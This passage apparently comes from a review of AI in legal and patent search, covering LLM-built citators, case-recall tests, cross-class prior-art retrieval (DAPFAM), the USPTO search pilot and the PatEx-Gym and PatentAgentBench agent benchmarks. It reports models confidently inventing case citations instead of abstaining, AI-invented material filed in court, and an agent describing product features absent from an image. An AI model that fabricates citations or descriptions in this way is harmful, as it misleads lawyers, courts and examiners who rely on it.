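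The table shows Gemini 2.5 Flash's results for each broad label. The counts add up to more than 239 because some relationships had two acceptable labels.

| Broad label | Relationships | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited or distinguished | 156 | 95% | 80% |
| Criticised or questioned | 49 | 79% | 55% |
| Invalidated | 30 | 84% | 70% |
| Conflict noted | 16 | 35% | 75% |
| Neutral | 10 | 33% | 50% |

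Lawyers would worry most about the third row. The model failed to give the label "invalidated" to nine of the 30 relationships that had it, though a few of the nine may have had another acceptable label. The test also included few neutral citations, whereas most citations in real decisions are neutral and a working citator has to pick out the negative ones. The scores can't be compared with Hellyer's failure rates for the commercial citators, which had to find the citing decisions as well as label them. The models in both tests date from 2025, and current ones may do considerably better.

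### Recalling and checking cases without a citator

Lawyers also ask chatbots for precedents, and some have filed the answers in court without checking them. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a public tracker that lists 2,203 court matters involving material invented by AI, 1,264 of them from 2026. It also cites an earlier evaluation of commercial legal research tools that search for documents before answering. These tools still gave false or unsupported answers to between 17 and 33 percent of queries.

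Chen, Yin and Zhou (2026), in *LegalCiteBench*, tested how well models recall precedents without search. They turned 1,000 court opinions into legal questions and asked 21 models for the precedents the court had cited. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had an F1 score of 6.8 out of 100 against the courts' own citations. Giving the models some of the citations and asking for the rest did not help, and no model reached 7 on that task either.

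The scores partly reflect a strict test, which counted a real and useful precedent as wrong if the court had not cited it and required the exact volume and page. But when the models did badly, they rarely declined to answer. For 20 of the 21 models, more than 94 percent of low-scoring answers named a specific case or citation. Telling the models to express uncertainty reduced confident inventions but did not produce more correct citations. A search agent should therefore treat a case it recalls as a lead to look up.

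The models were better at checking a citation than at recalling one, with scores from 40 to 96 on the two checking tasks. Looking a case up in a database will catch most invented ones, but it is harder to tell whether a real case supports the claim attached to it. *Is this Citation on Point?* (Verma, 2026) changed only the page number in genuine legal citations, so that they pointed to the wrong part of the right case. When models missed the change, it was because the case was on the same topic. Telling them to check the cited page made them catch more errors but also reject more good citations.

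### Citators built with language models

The Free Law Project, a nonprofit that runs the free case-law site CourtListener, is building an open-source citator. *Building a Citator with AI, A Progress Report* (Gao, 2025) describes how it works. A program called Eyecite first finds every reference in an opinion to an earlier case. This takes more than searching for full citations, because a judge may write "Miranda v. Arizona, 384 U.S. 436" once and afterwards only "Miranda" or "id.", meaning the case just cited. A language model then receives the six sentences before and after each reference, along with information on whether they come from the court's main opinion or from a dissent, since a dissenting judge cannot overrule anything.

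The project tested this on about 1,000 records from Supreme Court opinions, 149 of which involved an overruled case. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the only model with recall above 90 percent, and its F1 score was above 80 percent. Gao reports that a different model was the only one with precision above 80 percent, so Claude's precision must have been between 67 and 80 percent.

A model with that precision would raise many more false alarms for each overruling it found in a full collection, where overrulings are much rarer. Suppose a model finds 135 of the 150 overrulings in 1,000 records and wrongly flags 45 of the other 850, or about 5 percent. In a collection of 100,000 citations where one in a thousand overrules a case, the same model would find 90 of the 100 overrulings and wrongly flag about 5,300 other citations. Lawyers would have to check every flagged citation, or the developers would need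 to add a second, stricter test.

Several companies already sell their own citators. Besides Filevine, Ambrogi lists vLex, Paxton, Descrybe and Midpage, and says each took a different approach. Some developers still want people to check the labels. Law360's *Legora Plans 'Full Ontology Of Law And AI-Native Citator'* reports that Legora, a Swedish company, is hiring a team of lawyers as editors to make its software's case citations more accurate.

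*Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (2026) considered letting public defenders, who represent defendants unable to pay for a lawyer, search all American case law. It rejected the idea because it had no reliable automatic way to detect overruled cases. Its tool instead searches briefs that defenders have already written and internal documents that include alerts about overturned cases.

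## Patent search: prior art in another technical class

An inventor applying for a patent writes claims, numbered sentences that define what nobody else may make, use or sell without permission. A patent examiner searches the prior art for anything that would rule those claims out. Prior art includes nearly everything that was public before the filing date, in any language, so the document that rules out a claim may come from an unrelated industry and share few of the applicant's words.

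### A popcorn dispenser and an oil can

A patent claim fails for lack of novelty if a single earlier document discloses everything in the claim, or "anticipates" it, as patent lawyers say. That document can come from any field. The standard example is *In re Schreiber* (1997), decided by the Federal Circuit, the US appeals court for patent cases.

Stephen Schreiber applied for a patent on a cone-shaped top for a popcorn container. According to Quimbee's summary of *In re Schreiber*, the examiner rejected the claim because of a Swiss patent by Harz on a conical canister spout, which Harz had described as useful for dispensing oil.

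| Schreiber's claim | Harz's patent |
|---|---|
| A cone with a large opening at one end and a small one at the other | The same |
| The large end attaches to a container | The spout attaches to a canister |
| The small end lets out a few kernels when someone shakes the container upside down | No mention of popcorn, but a spout of this shape could do it |

Two of the three judges sided with the patent office. Schreiber had claimed a device, and finding another use for an old device does not make it new. The office had good reason to think that Harz's spout would also let out a few kernels at a time, and Schreiber had not shown otherwise.

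Judge Pauline Newman, in her dissent in *In re Schreiber*, relied on the rule that whatever would infringe a claim if it came later anticipates the claim if it came earlier. She argued that no court would find that an oil can infringed a claim to a popcorn dispenser, so it could not anticipate the claim either.

Under the majority's rule, the word most typical of an invention can be the least useful search term. A search for "popcorn" would have been very unlikely to find Harz. The examiner had to recognise that a spout for oil met the conditions of a claim about popcorn, much as the engineer had to recognise that a general theorem about ice applied to her propeller.

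A claim can also fail because the invention would have been obvious to a person of ordinary skill in the field. In judging this, the examiner may combine several documents, but under US law each must come from the inventor's own field or be reasonably pertinent to the problem the inventor was trying to solve.

The Federal Circuit applied that limit in *In re Oetiker* (1992). The patent office had rejected Hans Oetiker's improved hose clamp as obvious by combining an earlier clamp with a hook for fastening clothes. The court reversed because the office had not shown that someone working on hose clamps would look at garment fasteners. Two years later, in a case about a laptop computer, the same court accepted hinges from piano lids and kitchen cabinets as prior art because the inventor's problem was how to hinge a lid.

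An examiner therefore has to search beyond the invention's own technical class. A document from any field can show that the invention isn't new, and a document from another class can be used to show that it's obvious if it deals with the same problem.

### How an examiner searches

Patent offices sort documents by classification codes. Codes in the International Patent Classification (IPC) are hierarchical. In A61B 17/00, for example, A stands for human necessities, A61 for medical and veterinary science, A61B for diagnosis and surgery, and 17/00 for surgical instruments. The Cooperative Patent Classification (CPC), which the US and European offices run jointly, has the same structure with finer subdivisions. Most patents have several codes.

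Searching by classification code works across languages, and an examiner browsing a class can recognise a spout from its drawing, whatever the inventor called it. But she has to choose the right class. Popcorn packaging belongs under B65D, which covers containers, while an oil can may be under F16N, which covers lubrication. If she searches only B65D, she will miss any oil can that isn't also classified there.

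Searching by words lets her cross classes, provided that she describes what the invention is and does instead of what it is for. For Schreiber's application she might try

```
(cone OR conical OR tapered OR funnel)
AND (spout OR nozzle OR top OR lid)
AND (dispense OR pour OR discharge)
```

The first two lines describe structure and the third describes function. An English translation of Harz's patent would probably match all three. Adding "AND popcorn" would save her from looking through a great many funnel patents, but it would almost certainly remove Harz's.

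Once she has a close match, she can also follow its citations. If an earlier examiner cited an oil can against a salt shaker, that citation can lead her from the container class to the lubrication class.

Examiners also have software that looks for similar documents. IPWatchdog's *Design Patent Search Tool is Latest AI Feature for Examiners* (2025) reports that in March 2020 the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) began giving some examiners "More Like This", which starts from a document the examiner has chosen. By late 2022 most of them also had "Similarity Search". Washington Technology's *USPTO touts success in AI applications* (2025) quotes an official saying that examiners had used an AI search tool almost 850,000 times in the year to February 2025.

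The law firm OBWB points out in *AI Use at the USPTO* that Similarity Search ranks prior art by the application's text and ignores its figures. This is a gap for mechanical inventions, whose drawings may look alike even when their descriptions have little in common. CDO Magazine reports that the USPTO has since asked suppliers about an image search tool, on the grounds that searching by text and class is no longer enough for highly visual inventions.

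### DAPFAM: a test of search across classes

*DAPFAM* (Ayaou, Cavallucci and Chibane, 2025) measured how much worse search software does when the relevant patent is in another class. It grouped the filings for one invention in different countries into a patent family, so that the same invention would not appear several times in the results.

The researchers chose 1,247 patent families as queries, aiming for about ten from each three-character class, such as A61. Each query had full English text, a date of 2000 or later, and at least 100 citations to or from other patents. For each query, they drew about 20 families from its citations and labelled them relevant, then added about 20 uncited families at random. This produced 45,336 target families for the software to search.

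A query and a target count as the same domain if they share at least one three-character IPC code, including secondary codes. For example, a query with only H04 (telecommunications) and a target with only G06 (computing) are in different domains. By this definition, about 26 percent of the relevant families were in a different domain from the query. The average query had 16.2 relevant families in its own domain and 5.7 outside it.

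The researchers then ran 249 configurations of BM25 and a dense model. They varied which parts of the query patent the software used, which parts of the targets it searched, and whether it treated each target as a whole or in pieces.

Patents are long. The median target had 7,432 tokens (words or parts of words). A patent on a vending machine might describe a conical spout in a single paragraph, which will have little influence on a vector for the whole text. Ayaou and colleagues therefore also split the texts into passages of between 64 and 8,192 tokens and scored each passage separately. To combine the passage scores into one score for the family, they tried taking the highest, averaging the top three, averaging all of them, and adding them up.

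They also combined the BM25 and dense rankings. The two kinds of score are on different scales, so adding them directly would make little sense. Reciprocal rank fusion uses only the positions:

F(d) = sum over rankings j of 1 / (K + rankⱼ(d))

Here d is a document, rankⱼ(d) is its position in ranking j, and K is a constant that limits the advantage of the top positions. The method favors documents that both systems rank fairly high. With K = 60, a patent ranked 5th by BM25 and 40th by the dense model scores 1/65 + 1/100, or 0.025. A patent ranked 1st by BM25 and 500th by the dense model scores only 1/61 + 1/560, or 0.018.

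The table gives recall and nDCG within the first 100 results, for the best overall configuration of each kind.

| Method | Recall, all | Recall, same domain | Recall, other domain | nDCG, all | nDCG, same domain | nDCG, other domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25, whole documents | 32.8% | 39.5% | 13.7% | 0.273 | 0.303 | 0.053 |
| Dense, whole documents | 36.3% | 44.4% | 13.1% | 0.306 | 0.348 | 0.048 |
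| Fused, whole documents | 40.2% | 48.9% | 16.0% | 0.332 | 0.374 | 0.059 |
| BM25, passages | 34.7% | 41.8% | 15.2% | 0.293 | 0.326 | 0.059 |
| Dense, passages | 40.7% | 49.5% | 15.5% | 0.338 | 0.382 | 0.059 |
| Fused, passages | 41.7% | 50.6% | 16.5% | 0.348 | 0.391 | 0.063 |

The best method found only about one in six of the relevant patent families in other domains, compared with half of those in the same domain. For an average query, that is roughly one of six families in other domains and eight of 16 in the same domain.

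The dense model had a clear advantage over BM25 within a domain but almost none outside it, which is disappointing for a method meant to cope with differences in vocabulary. Ayaou and colleagues suggest that a model trained on general web text tends to retrieve patents that sound plausible but are legally irrelevant, while BM25 at least requires shared terms, but they did not test this explanation.

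Splitting texts into passages helped both methods. The dense model did best with passages of 1,024 to 2,048 tokens, and BM25 with 4,096 or more. For distant patents, scoring each family by its single best passage worked best, which makes sense if only one part of such a patent is relevant to the query. Adding up the passage scores favoured long patents and, with passages of 4,096 tokens, cut BM25's recall in other domains from 15.2 to 4.4 percent.

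The BM25 runs that averaged the top three passages look faulty. They found less than 4 percent of the relevant families at every passage length, while using the best passage or the average of all passages worked many times better. The table includes no figures from the top-three runs.

Searching the full text also made a large difference. Using the words in the query's title and abstract, BM25 found 13.7 percent of the distant families when it searched full texts, but only 9.3 percent when it searched titles and abstracts. An inventor's abstract describes what the invention is for, so the detail that matters to somebody in another field often appears later in the patent.

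### Reasons to doubt the size of the gap

Ayaou and colleagues say that results in other domains are "roughly five times lower", but this describes nDCG, and the gap in recall is closer to three times. The two measures differ partly because of how the results were scored. The best method's overall recall, 41.7 percent, is almost exactly the average of its recall in the two groups (50.6 and 16.5 percent), weighted by each group's share of the relevant families. This suggests that the researchers scored a single list of 100 results once for each group.

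In such a list, relevant patents from the query's own domain push the distant ones down. Suppose a query has 16 relevant families in its domain and six outside it, and a perfect search engine ranks all 22 at the top, with the six distant ones last. Recall for the distant families is 100 percent, but their nDCG is only 0.42 because their ranks, 17 to 22, are scored against ideal ranks of 1 to 6. Recall is therefore the fairer measure of how many distant patents the search engine missed.

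The labels are also less precise than "relevant" implies. DAPFAM counts a family as relevant if the query cites it or if it cites the query, but a later patent that cites the query cannot be prior art against it. In the United States, where 78 percent of the query families originated, both applicants and examiners supply citations, and some of those citations are only background. The researchers also sampled about 20 citations from 100 or more, so a patent that the query cites may be in the collection without being labeled relevant, and a search that finds it is marked wrong.

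Distant citations may also be weaker matches on average. An examiner might cite a nearby patent because it describes nearly the whole invention, and a distant one because it shows a particular kind of clip. The distant patent should then rank lower by any measure of overall similarity. European search reports could help test this, because they record whether a document defeats a claim alone, defeats it in combination with another, or is only background. If the gap remained among documents that defeat a claim alone, weaker relevance could not easily explain it.

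Three-character classes are a crude measure of the distance between fields. A61 covers both dentures and drugs. H04 and G06 count as different domains, even though an engineer who designs mobile phones can probably read a computing patent without much trouble. The other-domain group therefore includes patents from both neighbouring and remote fields, and search software may do even worse on the remote ones than the 16.5 percent average suggests.

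DAPFAM's results for dense retrieval come from one medium-sized general model, Snowflake's arctic-embed-m-v2.0, with compressed vectors. A larger model, or one trained on patents, might do better. Each run used a single query, but a search agent could try several. The researchers chose their best configurations and the fusion constant K on the same queries they used to report results, which slightly inflates the best scores.

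The small collection used in the test probably also makes the task look easier than it is. The first 100 results cover about one in 450 of its 45,336 families, but a patent office searches tens of millions of documents, and most of the additional ones would be candidates for the same 100 places. The 26 percent figure is not an estimate of how much prior art lies in other classes generally, because the researchers deliberately took similar numbers of queries from large and small classes, and only from patents with many citations.

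These doubts are more about how large the gap is than whether it exists. It appeared in both kinds of search and with both whole texts and passages, and fusion barely reduced it. But the data cannot show how much of the gap comes from unfamiliar vocabulary and how much from a looser relationship between the patents.

### Filtering by class

A simple way to shorten a list of results is to remove every patent outside the application's own classes. *FullRecall* (Ali, De Silva and Abas, 2025) describes a search system that depends heavily on those classes and reports that it found all the relevant patents in each of five test cases. Two earlier systems found between 0 and 50 percent of them.

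FullRecall first extracts key phrases from the official descriptions of the application's IPC codes. It then finds the sentences in the application closest in meaning to these phrases and ranks the noun phrases in them. A person uses the top noun phrases to write a query. The system runs the query and ranks the results by how close they are to the noun phrases.

Ali and colleagues built the collection for each test by selecting documents according to the application's IPC codes, to keep the search within the right technical field. But a relevant patent with none of those codes would not have been in the collection, so the system could not have found it, and the omission would not have lowered measured recall. The 100 percent is recall within the selected classes, for five applications, with a person's help.

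The codes also influence the query. If the official description of a container class mentions lids and closures, the system will favor sentences in the application about lids and closures. That may help within the class, but it makes the query less likely to contain the words an oil-can maker would use.

If 26 percent of the relevant patents share no three-character code with the application, as in DAPFAM, a filter that requires a shared code at that level would limit recall to at most 74 percent. Cross-domain recall would be zero by definition. Filtering by finer codes would exclude more of the relevant patents.

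Overall recall could still go up, because removing the other classes leaves more of the 100 places for patents in the application's own domain. The best DAPFAM method found 50.6 percent of the relevant patents in that domain and 41.7 percent of all relevant patents. Since about 74 percent of the relevant patents are in the application's domain, overall recall would rise if filtering raised the first figure above about 56 percent. A developer who looked only at overall recall would then think the filter had improved the system, even though it no longer found any patents outside that domain.

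An examiner who wants the benefits of a class filter can search twice, once within the application's classes and once with those classes excluded. The second list will contain more irrelevant patents, but patents from the application's own classes can no longer push those from other classes down the list.

### The US patent office's automated search pilot

In October 2025 the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) began testing whether applicants benefit from seeing automated search results before an examiner looks at their application. According to USPTO's *Automated Search Pilot Program* (2025), the AI tool uses the application's text, including the abstract and claims, and its CPC classification to search US patents, published US applications and a database of foreign patent documents. It ranks the results, and the applicant receives a list of up to ten documents.

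The office trained the underlying models on the text, classifications, and citations of patents, and on people's ratings of how similar documents were. It left out inventor and company names to avoid bias.

Applicants do not have to respond to the list, but they can amend their claims, ask the office to delay the examination, or abandon the application and get some of their fees back. The examiner has to consider the ten documents in the same way as other documents in the office's search files, but only has to put one on record if a rejection relies on it.

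A list of ten documents can be enough, because a single document can defeat a claim for lack of novelty. A list with Harz and nine useless patents would have saved Schreiber years of litigation. The length of the list matters less than whether it would include a document like Harz.

The tool uses the application's own class, which could make it miss prior art in other classes. According to the official notice, the class provides "contextual information", which could mean anything from a strict filter to a slight preference. The training data may have a similar effect, because patent citations, like the reference lists used to train AutoBool, contain only what earlier searchers found.

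There is also some doubt about which text the tool used. Borella, on the blog Patent Docs, relays a report from an April 2026 conference that the office's director, John Squires, had announced a second version that would search the claims. This implies that the pilot version used only the rest of the description, which contradicts the official notice. If the report is right, the tool looked for patents similar to the application as a whole and could easily have missed one that matched only the part the applicant wanted to protect.

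Few applicants took part. The office had planned to accept at least 1,600 applications by 20 April 2026, but IPWatchdog's *USPTO Pushes for More ASAP! Search Pilot Participants with Extended Deadline* (2026) reports that by 16 April the office had received 169 petitions and granted 76. In March the office had doubled the target to 3,200 and waived the fee, which was $450 according to Borella. The USPTO (2026) then extended the deadline to 1 June to gather more information about the pilot's effectiveness.

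The pilot has since closed, but in November 2026 the USPTO page about it still described the planned evaluation and gave no results. The plan covers the effect on applicants' decisions and whether the office could produce such lists on a larger scale, but does not mention measuring recall. The only account of the quality of the results comes from an anonymous patent attorney, who commented on the IPWatchdog article that of the ten documents a client received, three were "at best tangentially relevant" and the other seven were not even close. This is one unverified case, but it illustrates how a tool can return patents from distant fields without returning useful ones.

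An evaluation matters because the office is relying more on such tools while giving examiners less training. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *U.S. Patent and Trademark Office* (2026) that the office made both changes to reduce its backlog of unexamined applications, which fell from about 838,000 in January 2025 to 756,000 in August 2026. Examiners with less time to learn about a technology will probably find it harder to notice when the software has missed something. An earlier GAO report found that the office did not consistently follow good practice when designing its pilots.

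The office could test the tool's recall with records it will have anyway. For each application in the pilot, it could check how many of the documents the examiner cited in rejections were among the ten the tool listed, with a separate count for documents that share no class with the application. Since the tool's list may influence examiners, a second examiner would have to search for prior art on some of the applications without seeing it.

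## PatEx-Gym: search agents trained and tested on patent examination

The US patent office also wants to give its examiners AI agents. In October 2026, Graham reported in *USPTO looks to AI agents to ease examiner workloads* that Barry Schindler, acting commissioner for patents, said agents could shorten the review process to one year. The same month, Wang and colleagues released PatEx-Gym, an environment that tests how much of the relevant prior art such agents find.

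PatEx-Gym has 1,000 examination tasks, a collection of over a million patents and another of 52,000 scientific papers. An agent can search with Boolean queries, BM25, or BGE-M3, a general-purpose dense retriever. After at most 50 steps of searching and reading, it must write an office action, the letter in which an examiner accepts or rejects each claim and gives reasons. It also lists the references it relies on. The researchers compare its searches and its list with the references the human examiner cited.

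### From claim to reference

Suppose an agent receives Schreiber's application for the popcorn top. It splits the claim into a cone, a wide end that fits a container, and a narrow end that lets out a few kernels at a time. A search for "popcorn dispenser" returns popcorn machines, so the agent tries "conical spout with narrow outlet", and the results include Harz's patent for an oil can. The agent has to use the title and abstract, which do not mention popcorn, to decide whether to open the patent. If it does, it can compare the spout with each part of the claim, cite Harz, and reject the claim for lack of novelty.

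Wang and colleagues describe two real patent applications in AI. In one, the agent split the claim into concepts, reworded its query for the different search tools, checked the candidates, and gave each reference its own role in the argument. It kept the examiner's reference through every stage and reached the right decision on the right legal ground. In the other, the search returned the examiner's reference, but the agent never opened it. The legal grounds the agent gave were correct but incomplete.

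### Where agents lose references

The table shows recall at the three stages for some of the 13 models, along with how often the agent's final decision matched the examiner's.

| Model | Correct decisions | Searched recall | Visited recall | Selected recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 87.0% | 48.7% | 35.6% | 32.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 79.9% | 44.1% | 26.8% | 24.7% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 85.6% | 41.4% | 30.1% | 29.1% |
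| GLM-5.3 | 86.7% | 40.4% | 29.4% | 28.4% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 87.6% | 35.5% | 21.8% | 19.5% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 69.7% | 23.2% | 12.1% | 12.0% |
| PatEx-Agent (Qwen3.5-4B after training) | 82.9% | 38.7% | 23.2% | 18.2% |

Claude Opus 5 did best at every stage, but its searches missed about half of the examiners' references. It opened roughly 73 percent of the references it found and selected 91 percent of those it opened, so searching accounted for most of the references it missed. DeepSeek-V4-Flash found nearly as many references but opened only about 61 percent of them. Choosing better which results to open would help it considerably, even without better searching.

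### Many searches against one query

Wang and colleagues also compared the agents with retrievers that ran a single query for each application. To judge both on the same number of patents, they put the results of each agent's searches in order and counted only the first 10, 20, 50 or 100.

| Method | Recall@10 | Recall@20 | Recall@50 | Recall@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatEmbed-Large, one query | 22.7% | 28.6% | 38.2% | 46.0% |
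| Claude Opus 5, agent | 19.3% | 28.0% | 37.4% | 45.7% |
| PatEx-Agent, agent | 16.1% | 24.2% | 31.8% | 36.4% |
| BGE-M3, one query | 16.0% | 19.7% | 26.1% | 31.9% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, agent | 14.9% | 19.2% | 23.6% | 24.1% |
| BM25, one query | 12.8% | 15.2% | 19.7% | 23.9% |

A single query to PatEmbed-Large, a dense retriever trained on patents, found as many references as Opus 5 did across all its searching and reading.

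But Opus 5 did not have PatEmbed-Large. Its best single-query option was probably BGE-M3, which found 31.9 percent, so its extra steps added about 14 percentage points. Those steps made up for a weaker retriever and also produced a reasoned decision, which a ranked list does not include. Someone who only wants a list of candidates could get an equally good one from PatEmbed-Large with far less computation.

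Giving the small Qwen3.5-4B agent the better retriever, PatEmbed-Large, raised its recall within 100 patents only from 24.1 to 24.8 percent. That is about half of what a single PatEmbed-Large query finds without an agent. The agent may often have stopped early, since its recall hardly increased between the first 50 patents and the first 100. A stronger agent might use the retriever better. Developers could also run the single query first and let the agent add to the results. The gain would depend on whether the agent and the query find different references. Opus 5 and PatEmbed-Large had equal totals, but we can't tell from those totals whether they found the same references.

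### Training on a teacher's search records

The small model improved much more when Wang and colleagues trained it to imitate good searches. They had a larger teacher model, GLM-5.3, examine 10,000 US patents that were not in the test, and recorded its reasoning, queries, opened documents and final office action for each one. They judged each record by how the teacher had searched and how well it had supported its conclusions, so they did not need the examiners' references for these patents.

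They cut each record into turns. A turn consists of one or more searches followed by the documents the teacher opened, and the next search starts a new turn. They then scored four qualities:

- **Search efficiency.** This is the nDCG of the search results, treating the documents the teacher opened as the relevant ones.
- **Progress between queries.** The next query should respond to what the teacher has just read. Going from "popcorn dispenser" to "popcorn dispensing device" would score low, and going to "conical spout with narrow outlet" would score high.
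- **Support for the references.** A language model checks whether the passages the teacher opened support what the office action says about each reference.
- **Quality of the office action.** A language model checks whether the action deals with every claim and justifies each rejection. It does not see the correct answer.

The researchers discarded records that were incomplete, broken or too long, which left 6,321. They then compared every remaining record with every other. A record won a comparison if it scored higher on at least three of the four qualities, and the roughly 3,000 records with the most wins became the training data. Unlike an average, this ranking ignores how large a difference is, so one exceptionally high score cannot make up for three weak ones.

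Finally, they trained Qwen3.5-4B, a model with four billion parameters, to reproduce the teacher's reasoning and tool calls in these records. It was not trained to reproduce the search results, which come from the tools.

Because the method doesn't use examiners' citations, it can reward a search that finds something an examiner missed, but it depends on the teacher's judgement about what to open. The efficiency score is 1.0 for a turn in which the teacher opens only the first result and 0.19 if it opens only the 40th, so the teacher lowers its score by finding a patent in unfamiliar vocabulary well down the list. The record can still win if it does better on the other three qualities, and the score encourages queries that bring useful documents to the top.

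Opening a document is also an imperfect sign that a particular search was useful. *ITER* (2026) examined 67,934 cases in which an agent had opened a useful document. In 26.7 percent of them, an earlier search had already returned the document, but the agent had not opened it then. A method that credits each opened document to the latest search would miss the earlier search's contribution.

### What the small model learned

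Training raised the small model's searched recall from 23.2 to 38.7 percent. Qwen3.5-397B, which is about a hundred times larger, reached 30.4 percent. Training also nearly doubled the small model's visited recall and raised its selected recall by half. The trained model found 69.4 percent of the scientific papers that examiners had cited, almost the same share as Qwen3.8-Max, although it selected only 27.7 percent. The papers were probably easier to find because their collection is about a twentieth the size of the patent collection.

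Before training, the model selected about 52 percent of the examiner's references that it found, and afterwards about 47 percent. It opened a larger share of the found references after training but selected a smaller share of those it opened. The gain in selected recall therefore came from finding more references. These averages seem to contradict Wang and colleagues' conclusion that the model also became better at turning found documents into selected references.

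Choosing the training records carefully made a large difference. When the researchers trained the same model on 3,000 records picked at random, selected recall stayed at 12.0 percent and recall within the first ten patents fell from 14.9 to 11.6 percent. Imitating a stronger model is therefore not enough by itself. But the comparison doesn't show how much the tournament contributed. If the random records came from all 10,000, more than a third of them would have been records the first filter discards as unusable. Training on random records from the remaining 6,321 would separate the tournament's effect from the filter's.

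In another test, the agents could use only Boolean queries. Searched recall fell to 10.1 percent for the untrained model and 25.1 percent for the trained one, so the trained model must have learned to write better queries. But most of its normal performance came from dense retrieval. With BGE-M3 alone it reached 37.2 percent, close to the 38.7 percent it reached with all three tools.

### A Boolean model that stopped using patent classes

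A model can also learn Boolean searching from human experts. In *Teaching Language Models to Narrow Boolean Patent Searches from Search Feedback*, Kawano, Marusaki and colleagues (2026) used 38,397 Japan Patent Office reports that record experts' queries line by line, along with the documents they cited. A typical expert starts with a broad query and narrows it until the results are few enough to read.

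The researchers trained a nine-billion-parameter model to do the same by giving it credit for narrowing. The first query line that finds a cited document earns nothing. A later line earns credit if it still contains the document in a smaller set of results, according to the value

s(h) = 1 / (1 + (h/100)²)

where h is the number of results. Suppose there is one cited document. A first line that finds it among 1,000 results sets a starting value of 0.01. A second line that keeps it among 100 results has a value of 0.5 and earns 0.49, and a third that keeps it among 50 has a value of 0.8 and earns another 0.3. A line that loses the document earns nothing.

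For each cited document that a model found, the researchers recorded the size of the smallest set of results containing it. After five rounds of this training, the median size fell from 768 documents to about 49, compared with 282 for the experts. The model found 87.5 percent of the cited documents, and the experts found 96.6 percent. The experts' figure was almost certain to be high because the cited documents came from their own searches.

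The trained model had nearly stopped using patent classes. It used a classification code in 2.4 percent of its query lines, compared with 38.5 percent for experts. Kawano and colleagues explain that adding a word is the easiest way to narrow a search, and their reward does not distinguish it from adding a class. The model thus gave up one of the main ways to find documents that use unfamiliar terms. It was also given the technical areas from the expert's report, so the test cannot show whether it would have searched in another area unprompted.

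### Good decisions with missing references

In PatEx-Gym, Qwen3.6-27B decided the most applications correctly, 87.6 percent, but selected only 19.5 percent of the examiners' references. An agent can reach the right decision without finding the right documents. If most applications in a test were rejected, for example, an agent that rejected everything would score well without searching. The agents were also much worse at naming the legal grounds for a decision, with a best F1 score of 56.9 percent.

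Three language models graded the office actions, and their grades agreed only moderately with decision accuracy. The reported Kendall's τ was 0.55, which means that, ignoring ties, the two measures ranked a pair of tested models in the same order about 78 percent of the time. The three graders largely agreed with one another, but this does not show that patent examiners would agree with them.

The recall figures have a different weakness. An agent gets no credit for a relevant patent that the examiner did not cite. In *X-Embedding*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) acknowledge the same problem in training a retriever on documents that search reports mark "X", meaning that the document alone may defeat a claim. They used documents without the mark as examples of what not to retrieve, although some may be relevant. Kawano and colleagues avoid counting uncited documents as wrong by measuring the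 size of the result set instead of its precision. For PatEx-Gym, patent examiners could judge a sample of the uncited documents that agents selected, which would show how far the recall figures understate the agents' work.

Wang and colleagues also do not report separate recall figures for references in the application's own class and in other classes, although Ayaou and colleagues did so for single queries. If a quarter of the references were in other classes, a searched recall of about 49 percent could mean that Opus 5 found 60 percent of the references in the same class and 15 percent of the others, or that it found 49 percent of both. In the first case, it would be weak at finding references in other classes, as ordinary search software is. In the second, its repeated searches would have overcome one of the main difficulties of patent searching. Since patents carry classification codes,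 the researchers could calculate both figures from the search records they already have.

### PatentAgentBench: the same models in different software

A second benchmark from October 2026 shows how much an agent's recall depends on the software around the model. *PatentAgentBench* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 510 tasks from patent practice. The researchers work for PatSnap, which sells patent-search software. Each model ran in up to four harnesses, programs that pass a model its instructions and carry out its tool calls. The agents used a commercial service to search for patents.

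In 80 of the tasks, the agent received a description of an invention and had 15 minutes to list the prior art. The table shows the share of the reference patent families that appeared in the first 100 documents on its list.

| Model | Codex | Claude Code | Hermes | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 42.3% | 19.6% | 12.1% | 21.9% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 9.4% | 11.8% | 31.0% | 13.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | not tested | 19.4% | 21.6% | 1.1% |
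| Qwen3.8-Max | 21.6% | 9.6% | 5.2% | 10.7% |

GLM-5.3 found more than three times as many references in Codex as in Hermes, while GPT-5.6-Sol did the reverse. A model's score in one harness is therefore weak evidence of how well it searches in general. Some of the lowest scores reflect technical failures. Opus 5 delivered a usable answer in OpenClaw on only 22.5 percent of these tasks, and the rest counted as zero.

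These figures are closer to selected recall than to searched recall, because they cover only the documents an agent listed. GPT-5.6-Sol in Codex had the same recall in its first ten results as in its first 100, which suggests that it rarely listed more than ten. Its searches may have returned other references that it left out.

The best combination, GLM-5.3 in Codex, listed at least one reference family in 86.3 percent of the tasks, but its average recall was 42.3 percent. That might be enough for an examiner who needs only one document to reject a claim, but not for a company that needs to know about every patent that might block its product.

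Unlike the examiner who looked past the popcorn in Schreiber's claim, agents in two cases moved away from features that were essential to the invention. For an invention that recognises faces by radar, Kimi K3 searched for hand gestures and found none of the five reference families, while GLM-5.3 found all five. For a method of aligning X-ray equipment, GLM-5.3 in Hermes ranked a patent on visible light first and missed all three references, though it found two of them in Codex.

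Results also depended on the purpose of the search. When the task was to challenge an existing patent, Opus 5 in Hermes found 55.0 percent of the references, compared with 28.7 percent in Claude Code. Neither benchmark includes the strongest models of late 2026, which may do considerably better.

The agents did worst when they had to describe a picture in words. In 80 tasks they received an image of a product, described its shape, and used the description to search for protected designs that the product might infringe. No combination of model and harness found a reference design in more than 5 percent of the tasks. GPT-5.6-Sol described one metal tool as hair-thinning scissors with finger holes, which the picture did not show, and so searched for the wrong kind of product. The search service may also have contributed to the poor results, since it was built for novelty searches and not for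 comparing designs.

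## The Erdős problems: a language model finds published solutions

A paper that settles a mathematical question may never mention that question, just as a patent on an oil may never mention popcorn. Mathematicians can check a find more strictly than patent examiners can, because a theorem either implies the answer or it doesn't. In October 2025 two mathematicians used GPT-5, then OpenAI's leading model, to look for such papers and found published solutions to ten problems that a well-known list marked as open.

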